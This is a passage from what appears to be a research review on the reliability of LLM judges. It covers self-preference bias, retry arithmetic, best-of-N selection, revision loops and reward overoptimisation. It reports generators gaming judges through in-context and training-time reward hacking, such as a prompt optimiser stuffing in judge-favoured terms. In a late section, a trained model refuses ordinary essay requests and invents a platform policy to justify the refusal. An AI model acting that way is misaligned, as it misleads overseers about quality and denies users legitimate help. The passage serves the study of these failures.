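One proposed explanation for why a judge favours its own text is that it recognises it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed models pairs of news summaries. GPT-4 could tell its own summary from one by a person or another model 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on summaries of 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries grew with their accuracy. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition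 and preference.

Panickssery and colleagues also swapped the labels that showed who had written each summary. On one of two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary carried their own label, but on the other the swap made no clear difference. The researchers acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. Models were also worse at recognizing their own summaries when they saw one at a time, as a judge that approves or blocks output normally does. In that setting, GPT-4 rarely identified a summary as its own, even when it had written it.

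Wataoka and colleagues instead attribute self-preference to familiarity, which they measure by perplexity. A text has low perplexity for a model if the model gives its words a high probability, as it usually does with its own text. Most of the six open models tested favoured low-perplexity responses, four of them more strongly than people did. For those four, it made little difference whether the judge had written the response itself. The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, which showed the strongest self-preference.

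Later evidence suggests that familiarity explains at most part of self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge. The self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was still 1.48 on programming problems but only 1.03 on health questions. Self-preference was stronger for outputs that the judge identified as its own. Chae and colleagues found that each model had characteristic tastes in story ideas, but without labels the judges did not favour their own selections after the analysis controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges.

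Familiarity also can't explain why a rating changes when the same text moves to a different part of the conversation. A third explanation, commitment to an earlier turn, fits this better. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

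1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89%, so the models could often correct the mistake but did not do so unprompted. Tsui traces this to training examples, which seldom show a model correcting itself. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

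*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with questions about the latitude of cities. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, received advice after its first answer and could then change it. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid the first answer, but only 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible. In an easier task, the researchers replaced its earlier answer with an obviously wrong one, and the model changed it 74.5% of the time, so it was not simply copying the answer it was shown.

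Commitment, too, is probably only part of the explanation. If it were all of it, the judge should have inflated its rating just as much when another model's patch was placed in the judge's earlier turn. Khullar and colleagues found that the inflation was often much weaker with another model's patch, which suggests that something about the model's own text adds to the effect of position.

Studies also differ on whether reasoning helps. Tsui found little or no blind spot in models trained to reason at length, but in the study of self-attribution bias, extra reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. The models Tsui tested could correct an error while still working towards an answer, whereas those in the self-attribution study rated an action that was already finished.

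### What a fresh context removes and what it leaves

The obvious remedy is to ask for the verdict in a fresh context, where the judge has no earlier turn to be consistent with. Khullar and colleagues say this makes the failures they found relatively easy to avoid.

In ordinary reviewing, a model may gain little from checking its work in a fresh context rather than in the conversation that produced it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model review them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were real. Fresh-context reviews scored 28.6% and reviews in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original conversation scored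 21.7%, significantly worse than a fresh-context review.

These data are weak evidence against reviewing in a fresh context. Song excluded one of the three runs in the original conversation because its records could not be verified, and with that run included, the fresh reviews would have done significantly better. The planted errors were also not the model's own mistakes, so the experiment may have missed some self-attribution bias for the same reason that fixed examples do. Even so, the fresh reviews found only 27% of the errors.

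Tsui also tested mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes appeared in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They might have caught more if explicitly asked to check the text, but moving it to the user's message was not enough to make them catch most of the mistakes.

A fresh context can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a fresh context. On average, they accepted 71% of their wrong answers. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without being told who had written them. Even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each generator's errors were, all six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers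 than the others', with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

A model could produce this result without favouring its own work. If it has misread an image once, it is likely to misread it again, and its wrong answer will then look right. When Jin and colleagues had models solve the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. Medical images are a hard case because checking an answer often means reading the image again. The same models accepted fewer wrong answers about everyday images.

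### Checking by another model

Lu and colleagues also gave the judge only the problem and the answer, so the advantage they found for judges from other families can't be due to commitment to an earlier turn. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. A developer who upgrades to a stronger model and still has the model judge its own work may therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

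Similarity affects judging even between models from different families. Lu and colleagues converted each model's solutions into numerical vectors and compared them across models. Judges accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions more closely resembled their own. Models from different families can still share errors, but a judge that solves problems differently from the generator is more likely to notice a mistake.

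In two generations of Qwen models, reasoning training raised the miss rate on a model's own answers but made the model a better judge of other families' answers. Models with this training may already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model misses a mistake during these checks, it will probably miss it again when it judges the finished answer.

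The benefit of checking also depends on the task. It was greatest in mathematics and in puzzles such as Sudoku, where a solution can be much easier to check than to find. The gains were smaller for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Some safety judgements, such as whether a mixture of chemicals is toxic, also depend on factual knowledge, so checking may help less with them than with mathematics.

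A different model isn't automatically a better judge. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews on the same 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its difference from Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from Google, did no better alone than Claude did when reviewing its own work.

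## Retrying and revising until the judge accepts

Most of the miss rates so far are for judges that see each output once. But many systems ask the generator for another output when the judge rejects one, and each retry gives the judge another chance to accept a bad output by mistake. A generator can therefore get past a judge through retries alone, without any change to its weights.

### The arithmetic of retries

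Suppose a judge accepts 5% of bad outputs, and a generator produces only bad outputs for a particular task. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With three attempts, it is about 14%. To keep the risk over 20 attempts down to 5%, the judge would have to accept no more than about 0.25% of bad outputs. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) applies this kind of error budget to agents that improve themselves. The budget covers every call to the judge, including those that ended in rejection, because each call could have let a bad output through.

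The 64% figure assumes that the judge's errors on different attempts are independent, but real attempts resemble each other. If the generator makes the same mistake 20 times and the judge's verdict depends only on that mistake, the judge accepts all 20 outputs or none, and the risk stays at 5%. Now suppose the judge misses 10% of bad outputs on half of the tasks and none on the other half. The average miss rate is still 5%, but 20 attempts get a bad output through on 88% of the tasks in the vulnerable half, or 44% of all tasks. Correlation therefore lowers the overall risk but concentrates it on some tasks.

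*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured how much correlation between attempts matters when a generator retries a problem. Llama-3-8B solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. They actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Judges' mistakes cluster in a similar way. Of about 11,000 wrong answers to mathematics problems in Iyengar's data, a third got past at least six of eight LLM judges. This limits how much a second opinion on the same output can help. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* gives a formula for the number of independent votes needed per candidate. For 20 candidates and a total risk of 5%, each needs 109 votes, provided that no bad candidate has more than a one-in-three chance of being accepted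 in any single vote. An answer that fools most judges breaks this condition, and a majority vote will usually accept it.

### Hard tasks fill the accepted pile

The share of accepted outputs that are bad depends heavily on how many bad ones the judge sees. The table shows 10,000 attempts checked by a judge that accepts 90% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones:

| Attempts that are bad | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are bad |
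|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,100 | 50 | 0.6% |
| 95% | 450 | 475 | 51% |

Retrying a single task doesn't change these percentages if every attempt has the same chance of being good, but retries increase the share of accepted outputs that come from hard tasks. The judge accepts the first attempt at an easy task about four times in five, while a hard task takes 11 attempts on average. Without retries, the judge would reject the output for most hard tasks. With unlimited retries, it eventually accepts an output for every hard task, and half of those outputs are bad.

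An output accepted after many rejections is therefore more likely to be bad than one accepted early. If a system handles equal numbers of these easy and hard tasks, about 6% of the outputs accepted on the first attempt are bad, compared with 38% on the third and 51% on the fifth.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found a similar rise in mathematics. They had human experts recheck solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions to problems that had taken two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight. Two LLM judges that rechecked solutions also rejected more as the number of attempts rose, but they rejected only 24% and 13% in the last group. A developer who used either judge to audit that group would have found less than half the rejection rate that the experts did.

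*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent. One part of Aletheia writes a solution, a second checks it and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the system reaches a preset number of attempts. Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of 30 olympiad-level problems, with an accuracy of 98.3% according to human graders. On much harder PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60%, and its accuracy on those was above 82%.

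*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 run of Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The checker accepted 212 answers. Human mathematicians could classify 200 of these as right or wrong, and 137 of the 200 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. Only 13 answers solved the problem as Erdős intended it.

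The checker may also have been worse at judging harder proofs, so the mix of good and bad attempts might not explain the whole difference. But its miss rate on a single attempt could still have been low. About one in five of the problems that Aletheia failed to solve ended in a flawed answer that the checker had approved. A judge with a 5% miss rate would approve a flawed answer about that often if it checked five independent flawed attempts at each problem.

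The same reasoning applies to safety, although these measurements weren't made in safety settings. A low rate of bad outputs among ordinary requests is a poor guide to the rate for a user who keeps asking for something dangerous or an agent that keeps trying a forbidden action. Nearly all of their attempts are bad, so nearly all of the ones the judge accepts are bad too.

### Keeping the highest score

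Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Each score is the output's quality plus the judge's error, so the winner tends to be an output that the judge overrates. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, on average half of the winner's scoring lead over the average output comes from error, regardless of N.

Even random errors by the judge can cancel most of the benefit of selection. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model answered grade-school mathematics problems correctly 21% of the time. Choosing from 32 answers with a perfect judge raised this to 77%. Reversing 10% of the judge's verdicts at random lowered accuracy to 53%, and reversing 30% lowered it to 29%. A majority vote among the answers, with no judge, reached 46%.

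Rare scoring errors can make selecting the highest-scoring output worse than taking a single draw. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with five possible outputs. The output with the highest score appears in only 0.5% of draws, and its true value is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single draw has an average value of 0.31. The average value of the selected output peaks at 0.68 with eight draws, because the system usually finds a good output and seldom draws the rare bad one. With 100 draws, the rare output appears 39% of the time, and the system selects it whenever it appears. The system selects another overrated output in most of the remaining cases, and the average falls to 0.29. A test on 200 ordinary draws would include the rare output only once on average.

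Wahi's numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a judge's accuracy on a fixed test can be a poor guide to how well it selects outputs. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the same warning about reward models in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* and recommend testing them in their intended use.

Keeping the top-scoring answer can work better or worse than choosing at random among the answers a judge accepts. Iyengar tested a score that combined many judges and reward models. On mathematics, keeping the top-scoring answer gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for choosing among accepted answers. On graduate-level science questions, it gave about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call.

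Zhou extended the earlier coding test, in which Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, to best-of-N with 16 programs for each of 120 problems. With one program per problem, the judge approved about 47% of the programs and 27% worked, a gap of 0.20. (The gap of 0.28 given earlier for this task excluded unreadable verdicts.) When the judge could choose from all 16, it approved 88% of the programs it selected but only 29% worked, so the gap grew to 0.588.

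This is surprising at first, because the judge accepted working programs much more often than broken ones. But it was probably better at telling easy problems from hard ones than at telling good programs from bad ones for the same problem, and only the second ability helps in choosing among attempts at one problem. Iyengar saw a mild form of this in a judge of software patches, whose AUC was 0.79 across all patches but 0.75 among patches for the same issue.

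Zhou then had other models judge the same programs. A larger judge, Qwen3-8B, still produced a gap of 0.378. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was −0.106 under strict instructions, because the judge rejected too many programs, and 0.722 under lenient ones. Selection on mathematics gave a similar result, a gap of 0.348, when Ministral-3-8B judged 16 of its own answers to each problem from AIME 2024, an American competition. This is weaker evidence because there were only 30 problems and about a third of the final answers were unreadable.

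### Revising in response to the judge

Best-of-N attempts are independent, but in a revision loop the generator sees the judge's response and changes its output accordingly. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of how this can go wrong. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each revised 23 college application essays five times, acting as both author and judge. In every round, the judge gave written advice and scores from 1 to 10. Three people scored each version by the same criteria without seeing its history.

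With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose far above the human scores, which fell at the last revision. When GPT-3.5 scored the same essays in a fresh context, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the revision loop and not from a general difference in how GPT-3.5 and people score essays. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, which is judge hacking without any change to the model's weights.

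The gap was largest when the author and judge both saw the same three previous rounds, and smaller when both saw one. When one saw more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that seeing the same history leads both the author and the judge to misread the criteria in the same way. The judge and the human raters agreed most on grammar and punctuation, the most objective of the four criteria, and diverged on depth, detail and style. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but people rated its later essays higher too. Both models date from 2023, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect is today.

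How quickly a loop can learn to satisfy a judge depends on what the judge sends back. Suppose an output passes only if ten yes-or-no features all suit the judge, and the generator doesn't know the right setting for any of them:

- After a bare rejection, the generator knows only that one combination failed, and it may have to try all 1,024.
- If the judge returns a score that counts the correct features, the generator can change one feature at a time and keep each change that raises the score. This takes about a dozen attempts.
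- If the judge writes down which features are wrong, the second attempt can pass.

The features a judge criticizes could be real faults in the output or quirks of the judge. Detailed feedback therefore helps a model both improve its output and fool the judge faster, and a developer looking only at the judge's scores can't tell the two apart.

### When the loop rewrites a prompt

Some systems use the judge's scores to improve an agent's standing instructions. An optimiser model rewrites the instructions, the agent works through a set of test cases, and the system keeps the new version if the results are at least as good as before. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on months of running such loops, mostly for reviewing contracts and legal compliance.

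In one case, the optimiser told the agent to open every explanation with standard text full of terms that the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects. Some of the rise may have come from the judge wrongly rejecting fewer correct explanations, because Wahi also saw this kind of judge reject a correct explanation for lacking a stock phrase. Still, someone reading only the pass rate would have concluded that the agent had improved greatly. Unlike a lucky retry, which affects one output, a trick in a shared prompt affects every later output.

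In a separate failure, Wahi tuned the prompt of a code-quality judge on 15 software directories until its scores matched the reference scores 80% of the time. Agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54 directories, which included those 15. This implies agreement of only about 41% on the other 39. Part of that drop may come from the reference scores, since people had scored the 15 tuning directories but a model had scored the rest.

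Rewording the judge's criteria didn't help. Four rounds of changes left agreement on the full set between 43% and 46%. It reached 51.9% only when Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score. That is a gain of three directories over the original prompt, too few to show that changing the output order caused it.

### The case for deterministic checks

Wahi concludes that an LLM judge should advise and that fixed rules should determine the final decision. Before a new prompt takes effect, a program checks that it contains few added examples and few edits, has no instruction to read files or run commands, and still produces output in the required format. If any check fails, the system rejects the prompt even if the LLM judge approves it. Wahi's reasoning is that persuasive wording, which can sway a judge, can't change the result of a count or a format check.

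In about 50 rounds of optimisation, the system's safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of the changed prompts had already passed both the fixed rules and the LLM reviewer, and the problem appeared only when the agent reran the test cases. One of the six cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the test cases caught more problems than any single rule that checked the prompt's text, although an LLM judge still graded the results in some test sets.

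Deterministic code can also reward the wrong thing. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a judge's criteria with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning readable scores. The program that read the scores filled in 3 out of 5 every time, which happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real scores. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system selected the broken prompt.

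Deterministic checks, such as test programs, can't be persuaded, but a generator can still satisfy them without doing the task. Iyengar found that the original tests in a standard set of programming problems passed 31% of the GPT-4o programs that a larger set of tests showed to be wrong, but only 1.5% of those from a much weaker model. In an earlier study reprinted in *SpecBench* (2026), agents repeatedly revised code to improve a measured score. In 73.8% of runs on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, the score improved without a gain on the real task.

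### Retry limits and fresh test cases

Limiting retries gives the judge fewer chances to miss a flaw and the generator less feedback to use. Wahi's system allows three attempts after a rejection. The optimiser keeps the reviewer's objections between attempts, and Wahi acknowledges that a change approved on the third attempt may only be better at satisfying the reviewer.

Too strict a limit also has a drawback. When Iyengar's software agent had one attempt at each issue, rejecting patches that the judge scored below 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent could not try again. The best policy was to use no judge when the agent had one attempt, a lenient threshold when it had two, and a stricter one when it had four or more. In this calculation, a wrong patch counts as no worse than no patch. Where a bad action can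 do serious harm, a strict threshold may be worth using even on the first attempt.

Testing on new cases shows whether a loop has learned the answers to the old ones. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used held-out questions to expose prompts that had gained points by including answers to the training questions. Wahi sets some cases aside at the start and never shows them to the optimiser. On the largest test set, results improved by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back, which suggests a real gain. Most of Wahi's held-out sets had only four to eight cases, too few to detect anything but a large failure.

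Exposing the trick of using vocabulary the judge scores highly takes a different judge or, better, a gold label, because the trick would work just as well on new contracts with the same judge. A different judge can also provide evidence that an improvement is real. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) reports that prompts optimised with one Llama model as the judge kept their lead over a rival method's prompts when judges from other model families rescored the answers. Those judges had reference answers to compare with, so they were less likely to share the first judge's mistakes.

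Held-out cases also become less useful with repeated use. If developers repeatedly check the held-out score and keep whichever version does best, they are optimising for that score too, even if the optimiser has no access to the cases. Wahi therefore recommends a final set of cases that nobody has used to choose between versions.

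## Training a generator against a judge

Retries leave the generator's weights as they were, whereas training makes whatever the judge accepts more likely in every later answer.

In reinforcement learning, the generator writes several outputs for a task, the judge scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated generator then writes new outputs, and the cycle repeats. Because the algorithm uses only the scores, it reinforces an output that the judge scored highly by mistake as strongly as one that deserved the same score.

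### How errors become habits

Take a problem that the generator can't solve. Nine in ten of its answers are clumsy, and the judge accepts 10% of those. The rest are polished but just as wrong, and the judge accepts 90% of those. As a simple model of training, let each round multiply the share of each kind of answer by the rate at which the judge accepts it, then rescale the shares to add up to 100%:

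| | Polished wrong answers | Judge's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 18% |
| After one round | 50% | 50% |
| After two rounds | 90% | 82% |
| After three rounds | 99% | 89% |

Every row has the same judge and zero accuracy. The miss rate rises because training changes which wrong answers the judge receives.

A widely used training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each output with others written for the same prompt. The generator writes a group of outputs, often eight, and the judge gives each one a reward *r*. The output's advantage is

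*A* = (*r* − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

GRPO makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and it limits how much any one step can change these probabilities.

Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, and the judge gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. If the judge rejects all eight, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the generator learns nothing. If the judge accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the other seven get about −0.4. On problems the generator can't solve, the training signal therefore comes entirely from the judge's mistakes.

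Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the early self-rewarding experiments used, learns from pairs of outputs. Call the output the judge prefers *y*⁺ and the other *y*⁻. Training reduces the loss

−log σ( *β* [ log( π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺) ) − log( π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻) ) ] ),

where π is the probability under the current generator, π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference model (usually the starting model), σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant that controls how closely training keeps to the reference. The loss falls as the generator favours *y*⁺ over *y*⁻ more strongly than the reference does. If both outputs are wrong, DPO still pushes the generator towards the one the judge found more convincing.

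DPO can train on a fixed set of pairs. In online DPO, the current generator keeps writing new pairs for the judge to compare, so the judge assesses outputs that its earlier verdicts helped to shape. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used online DPO to train story-writing models in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*.

GRPO uses the size of the judge's scores, whereas DPO needs only their order. *R3* (2025), a study of reward models that write out their verdicts, found DPO generally stronger and more stable than GRPO, and attributed the difference to badly calibrated scores. However, DPO does not protect against a judge that ranks outputs in the wrong order.

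### Quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how real quality changes as a generator is optimised against a judge. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as judges. They then optimised a generator against one of these judges and scored its responses with the gold model.

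They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far optimisation had moved the generator. It is the average, over the optimised generator's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under that generator to its probability under the original one. It is zero if the two models are identical. For best-of-N sampling it is log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, or about 6 for 1,000 attempts and 10 for 60,000.

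With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the change in gold reward followed one curve for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

- Best-of-N: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the judge and differ between the two methods. (This *β* is unrelated to the one in DPO.) Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-N, the peak is at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and the improvement is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1), and the improvement is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. At greater distances, the generator is worse than when it started, although the judge's scores have kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data from up to 1,000 attempts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

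Normally distributed errors that are independent of quality reduce the gain from selecting high scores but don't reverse it, so they can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the judge's training data. For example, a judge may have learned to prefer longer answers because they were better in its training data. Optimisation then produces answers so long that the extra length no longer makes them better.

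Larger judges and more training data gave better results, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the generator moves away from its starting point, had a similar effect to stopping training early. It did not improve the gold reward at any given distance from that starting point, though the researchers suspected that this result depended on their training settings. They also warned that the curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a judge, which the models they tested could not do.

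*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in DPO and related methods, which train no separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning fit these methods with half the error of a simpler quadratic curve. The paper measured quality by GPT-4's preferences, again using an LLM judge in place of people. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each repetition helps less.

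Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for a simplified setting in which the gold rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed. The average gain in gold reward can't exceed

σ √( 2 min{ *K*, log(1 + 2*pM*) } ),

where σ is now the standard deviation of the gold rewards, *K* is the allowed KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, and *p* is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving the generator further can't raise this limit and risks overoptimisation.

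Extra data helps only a little because the KL divergence it supports grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every response were relevant to every prompt, 10,000 comparisons would support a KL divergence of about 9.9, and 100,000 would support about 12.2. This tenfold increase in data would raise the largest possible gain by only 11%. The predicted form closely fitted the results of the researchers' experiments, but the experiments used best-of-N and a direct reweighting of outputs rather than training a generator's weights.

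### A model trained on its own verdicts

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the judge was a separate model, and quality improved before it declined. Zhou's July 2026 experiment rewarded a model for passing its own audit, and quality never rose appreciably. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer questions from GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics problems behind Zhou's earlier figures, without writing out its reasoning. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them itself. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

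Acceptance rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%, averaged over three runs on the 1,319 test questions. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, the miss rate rose from 65% to 91% and discrimination fell from 0.31 to 0.06, so the verdict gave almost no information about whether an answer was correct. The model had judged only about a thousand answers during training. In a longer, five-round test, acceptance stayed around 90% and accuracy did not clearly improve.

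The same model generated and judged the answers, so training could have made it a more lenient judge. To check this, Zhou had the original model judge wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

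Zhou also repeated the training with a reward for matching the known answer, keeping the algorithm and the questions the same. In this run, the gap between acceptance and accuracy moved by less than one percentage point, and accuracy rose by three points. This shows that the judge's verdicts, not DPO itself, caused the inflation. It is weaker evidence that the judge prevented the model from learning mathematics, because the model learned little even from correct labels in such a short run.

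When the generator reasoned at length before answering, the gap was 0.09 to 0.13, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 for Qwen3 models of four sizes that answered without reasoning. In a single run with the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but the generator gave far fewer of them.

Zhou then ran the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B, changing only the random seed, which determines chance events such as which answers the model samples. In three runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no significant change in accuracy, and the miss rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two, acceptance fell slightly and the miss rate did not rise. If judge hacking truly occurs in three out of five runs, a developer who trained the model twice would see none in either run about one time in six.

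Answer length is also an unreliable warning sign. In the three hacked Gemma runs, the share of answers cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%, whereas the wrong answers that the judge accepted from Qwen had become shorter.

### Refusing, and inventing a rule to justify it

A program can check a language model's answers to mathematics problems, but not its responses to most of what people ask. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary requests in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9 for following the instructions and for being helpful, accurate and harmless.

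The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges to reproduce these scores. Some gave a score directly, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers trained the reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, then rewarded them for accurate scores. They then used GRPO to train three generators, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against these smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

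When judges gave a score directly, most generators eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then collapsed. This matched the pattern from 2022. Using a larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the collapse, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented it.

When generators were trained against reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, but the generator built on Llama-3.1-8B had stopped doing what users asked. Asked for a 350-word essay on which habits to change to become successful, it refused, invented a platform policy that banned such essays, and praised its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 examples and found that it did this consistently. In the judgement they published, the gold judge treated the invented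 policy as real and awarded a 9. The judge's instructions already included rules against manipulation, and adding rules aimed at this pattern didn't help.

The outputs also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where a different judge, GPT-4.1, compared the generator's responses with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The generator scored 89.6% on creative writing, higher than Gemini 2.5's 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A version trained against a judge that compares pairs of responses scored about 91% on creative writing and 86% on hard prompts.

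Tests of the judges on fixed examples gave no warning. The next table shows how closely four of them agreed with the gold judge on 738 examples, using Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement:

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, direct score, with the gold judge's marking criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, with reasoning | 85.9 | High |
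| 8B, with reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The judge with the best agreement still led to a collapse, while the one with the worst led to high gold scores that the generator got by refusing to answer. The examples were responses from ordinary models that had not been trained against these judges, so a judge could score them accurately and still fail on the outputs that training would later produce. There was a different reason why Arena-Hard-V2 didn't reveal the problem. An LLM judge produces its score, so an output that fools the judge also raises the benchmark score.

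This is a particular concern for safety judges because they often have to decide whether a rule forbids an answer. The gold judge took the rule from the text it was judging. A generator trained against a safety judge with the same weakness could learn to refuse harmless requests while its safety score rose. The overly harsh models in *Constitutional AI* show a milder form of this problem. Inventing a rule that permits a harmful action would be more dangerous. Liu and colleagues didn't test that, and counting refusals of harmless requests wouldn't reveal it.

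It is less clear why the gold scores stayed high only with reasoning judges. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's reasoning to imitate, the gold scores collapsed as before. They conclude that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning is important. But the smaller judges may also have copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, in which case a trick that fooled a smaller judge would tend to fool the gold judge too.

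### When judge rewards help

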